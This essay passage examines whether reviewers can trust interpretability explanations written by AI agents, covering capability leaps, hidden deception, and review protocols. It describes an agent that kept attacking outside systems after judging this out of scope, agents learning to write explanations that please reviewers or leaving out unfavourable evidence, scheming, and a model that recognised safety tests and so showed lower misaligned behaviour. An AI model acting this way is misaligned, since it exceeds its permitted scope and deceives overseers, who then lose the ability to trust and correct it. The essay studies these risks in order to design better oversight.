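The argument for expecting intuitions to last is that models change in steps, so researchers can test an intuition on each new generation, drop it if it fails, and approach the strongest models with expectations that were true of slightly weaker ones. Karne compared Gemma models and found a pattern that stayed the same at each step. Other patterns change, such as the role of induction heads in few-shot learning, which has declined.

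There is little direct evidence on whether intuitions help reviewers catch errors. In Bai's study, the experts found 20 problems that the evaluator missed, even though both used the same checklist. But the study did not compare experienced interpretability researchers with other careful reviewers, so the experts' advantage may have come from general scientific skill. A better test would give both groups a mixture of true and false explanations of the same model and see which group was better at telling them apart. The transformers in Khan's benchmark would suit this test because their true mechanisms are known.

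### A leap in capability

Updating intuitions step by step works only if the steps are small. If a company's next model is far stronger than any that researchers have examined, they may have no intermediate model on which to notice that an expectation no longer holds. Even successive releases can differ considerably. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A reviewer who expected difficult reasoning to appear in the written text, as it often had in earlier models, would miss more of it in this one.

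Interpretability tools, like intuitions, can stop working on larger models. Henry (2026) notes in *Whatever the Odds* that an interpretability toolkit may assume that concepts are directions, and that researchers would need something else if this stopped being true of a superintelligent model. Reviewers can partly address this problem by testing predictions that follow from positive claims. If an agent reports a direction for "France" in a new model, changing that direction should change the model's answers about France. If the answers stay the same, the reviewer knows that something is wrong, even without knowing how the model represents countries.

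Negative claims are harder to test. Henry quotes Neel Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so "tells us little". If an agent reports no sign of deception, the model may be honest, or it may represent deception in a form the agent's tools cannot detect. A reviewer could train a known hidden behaviour into a copy of the model and check whether the agent finds it. Success would show that the tools work on at least one hidden behaviour in that model, though a behaviour that arose in ordinary training might be harder to find.

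There is no available answer for a leap in capability so large that these checks also fail. Nanda does not expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but he thinks helping with the systems that come before it would be enough to justify the work.

### Concepts that reviewers lack

A reviewer may favor explanations that use familiar concepts, and so reject a true explanation or accept a false one. It is best to judge an explanation by how well it helps a person or a separate model predict the results of new inputs and interventions, compared with predictions made without it. This test can work even if nobody finds the concept natural, just as grandmasters chose more of AlphaZero's moves after studying examples of ideas they could not name.

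Choosing the new inputs still takes some understanding of the concept. Someone who reads only English might test a label for political leaders on fifty English articles and never think to try Serbian ones. Guessing where an explanation might fail would be even harder for a concept that no person has. An AI system could suggest difficult cases, but the reviewer would then depend on that system's judgement about what to test.

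### Authors who are mistaken or have an interest in the result

AI authors make ordinary mistakes, such as treating a correlation as a cause. They may also produce work that serves a goal other than finding the truth. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent reasoned that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. An interpretability agent trained to earn high ratings could similarly learn to write explanations that reviewers like. An agent with an interest in keeping a model in use could leave out evidence against it.

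Plausibility helps much less in such cases, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 60% of an agent's explanations are correct. A reviewer finds 90% of the correct ones plausible, but only 30% of the wrong ones. Among the explanations that seem plausible, the share that are correct is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 82%

so the reviewer's intuition is useful. If the agent learns to make its wrong explanations look as plausible as its correct ones, the 30% becomes 90% and the share falls back to 60%. The reviewer's intuition then adds nothing, even if every belief behind it is true. The more widely reviewers share an intuition, the easier it is for a system to learn what will satisfy them.

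Now suppose the reviewer uses an experiment that 90% of correct explanations pass but only 10% of wrong ones do. Of the explanations that pass, 93% are correct. If the agent seeks approval, this holds only if it cannot prepare for the experiment. Someone else should therefore choose the test inputs after receiving the explanation, and the agent should have to submit all its attempts, including failed ones.

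Some evaluations already separate these roles. In Bai's study, one agent repeated an experiment without access to the original report, and another compared the two sets of results. Khan's group had two different models grade explanations and kept the lower score, partly because models can favour their own writing. These precautions protect well against mistakes and self-preference, but less well when several systems share a blind spot or an interest.

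In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks at alignment research more broadly and thinks people have a real chance of automating it safely. He expects experimental research to be easier to evaluate than conceptual research, and hopes that progress on experimental work will help people trust AI systems with conceptual work. He treats scheming, in which an AI system deliberately and secretly works against its overseers, as an additional danger that better evaluation might not remove.

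Interpretability is mostly experimental, so Carlsmith's argument gives some reason for optimism about it. Some of the work is conceptual, however. For example, an experiment can show that a feature makes a model more likely to state falsehoods, but whether "deception" is the right name for that feature also depends on what counts as deception. A misleading name could lead a reviewer to think that the model has no other way to deceive.

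### Expectations about models and habits of testing

Researchers who study small models develop both expectations about what is inside a network and habits of testing. For example, they may come to expect that a few attention heads account for a behaviour, which can be false in a stronger model. They also learn to remove random heads from the same layers, as a comparison, before believing that particular heads matter. That test applies however many heads the behaviour depends on.

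Testing habits depend partly on the model. Ablation can understate a component's importance if backup components take over, and retraining an SAE on a randomised copy of a trillion-parameter model might cost more than a reviewer can afford. A reviewer can usually tell when a test has become weak or too expensive, and can say so, but gets no such warning when an expectation is outdated.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks to focus on more immediate safety problems. They argue that researchers' existing skills, tools and tastes carry over to these problems, even though the original goal still seems far out of reach. They also write that researchers easily fool themselves, and recommend checking progress with proxy tasks, which are objective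 tasks that success on the real goal should make easier.

The team's main example is its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For much of 2024, the team measured progress by how accurately and sparsely SAEs reconstructed activations, and learned little about whether the features were useful. It then tested a prediction that had seemed reasonable, that classifiers built on SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar data. The prediction proved mostly false, and the team discovered this only by comparing the classifiers on a task with a clear result.

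The team also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first and use complicated ones only when those fail. They cite Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. This showed that the original result was misleading, and it did not require a full account of the model. One commenter objected that choosing research by its expected impact can steer people away from the open-ended curiosity behind many scientific discoveries. Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that the more ambitious work could succeed with more time.

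Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, and that it now gives more weight to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why its models misbehaved. The team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but easier to translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses these translations in monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

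These translations are also explanations written by AI systems, so they need the same controls. Karne points out that a description of a model's internal state, like a feature label, can be accurate on the inputs used to build it and fail unnoticed on others. Researchers would therefore need to test a monitor on other languages and unusual tasks before trusting it to describe a model's internal state.

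Cammarata is more optimistic about understanding networks in detail and hopes that automated researchers will do much of the work. If he is right that individual neurons are readable, these agents would be easier to supervise, because people could check each neuron's description separately instead of judging one long account of the whole model. To test whether neurons are still readable in a stronger model, a reviewer could draw a random sample of the agent's descriptions and have someone else choose new text. The reviewer could then measure how well the descriptions predict when the neurons activate and what changes when they are switched off.
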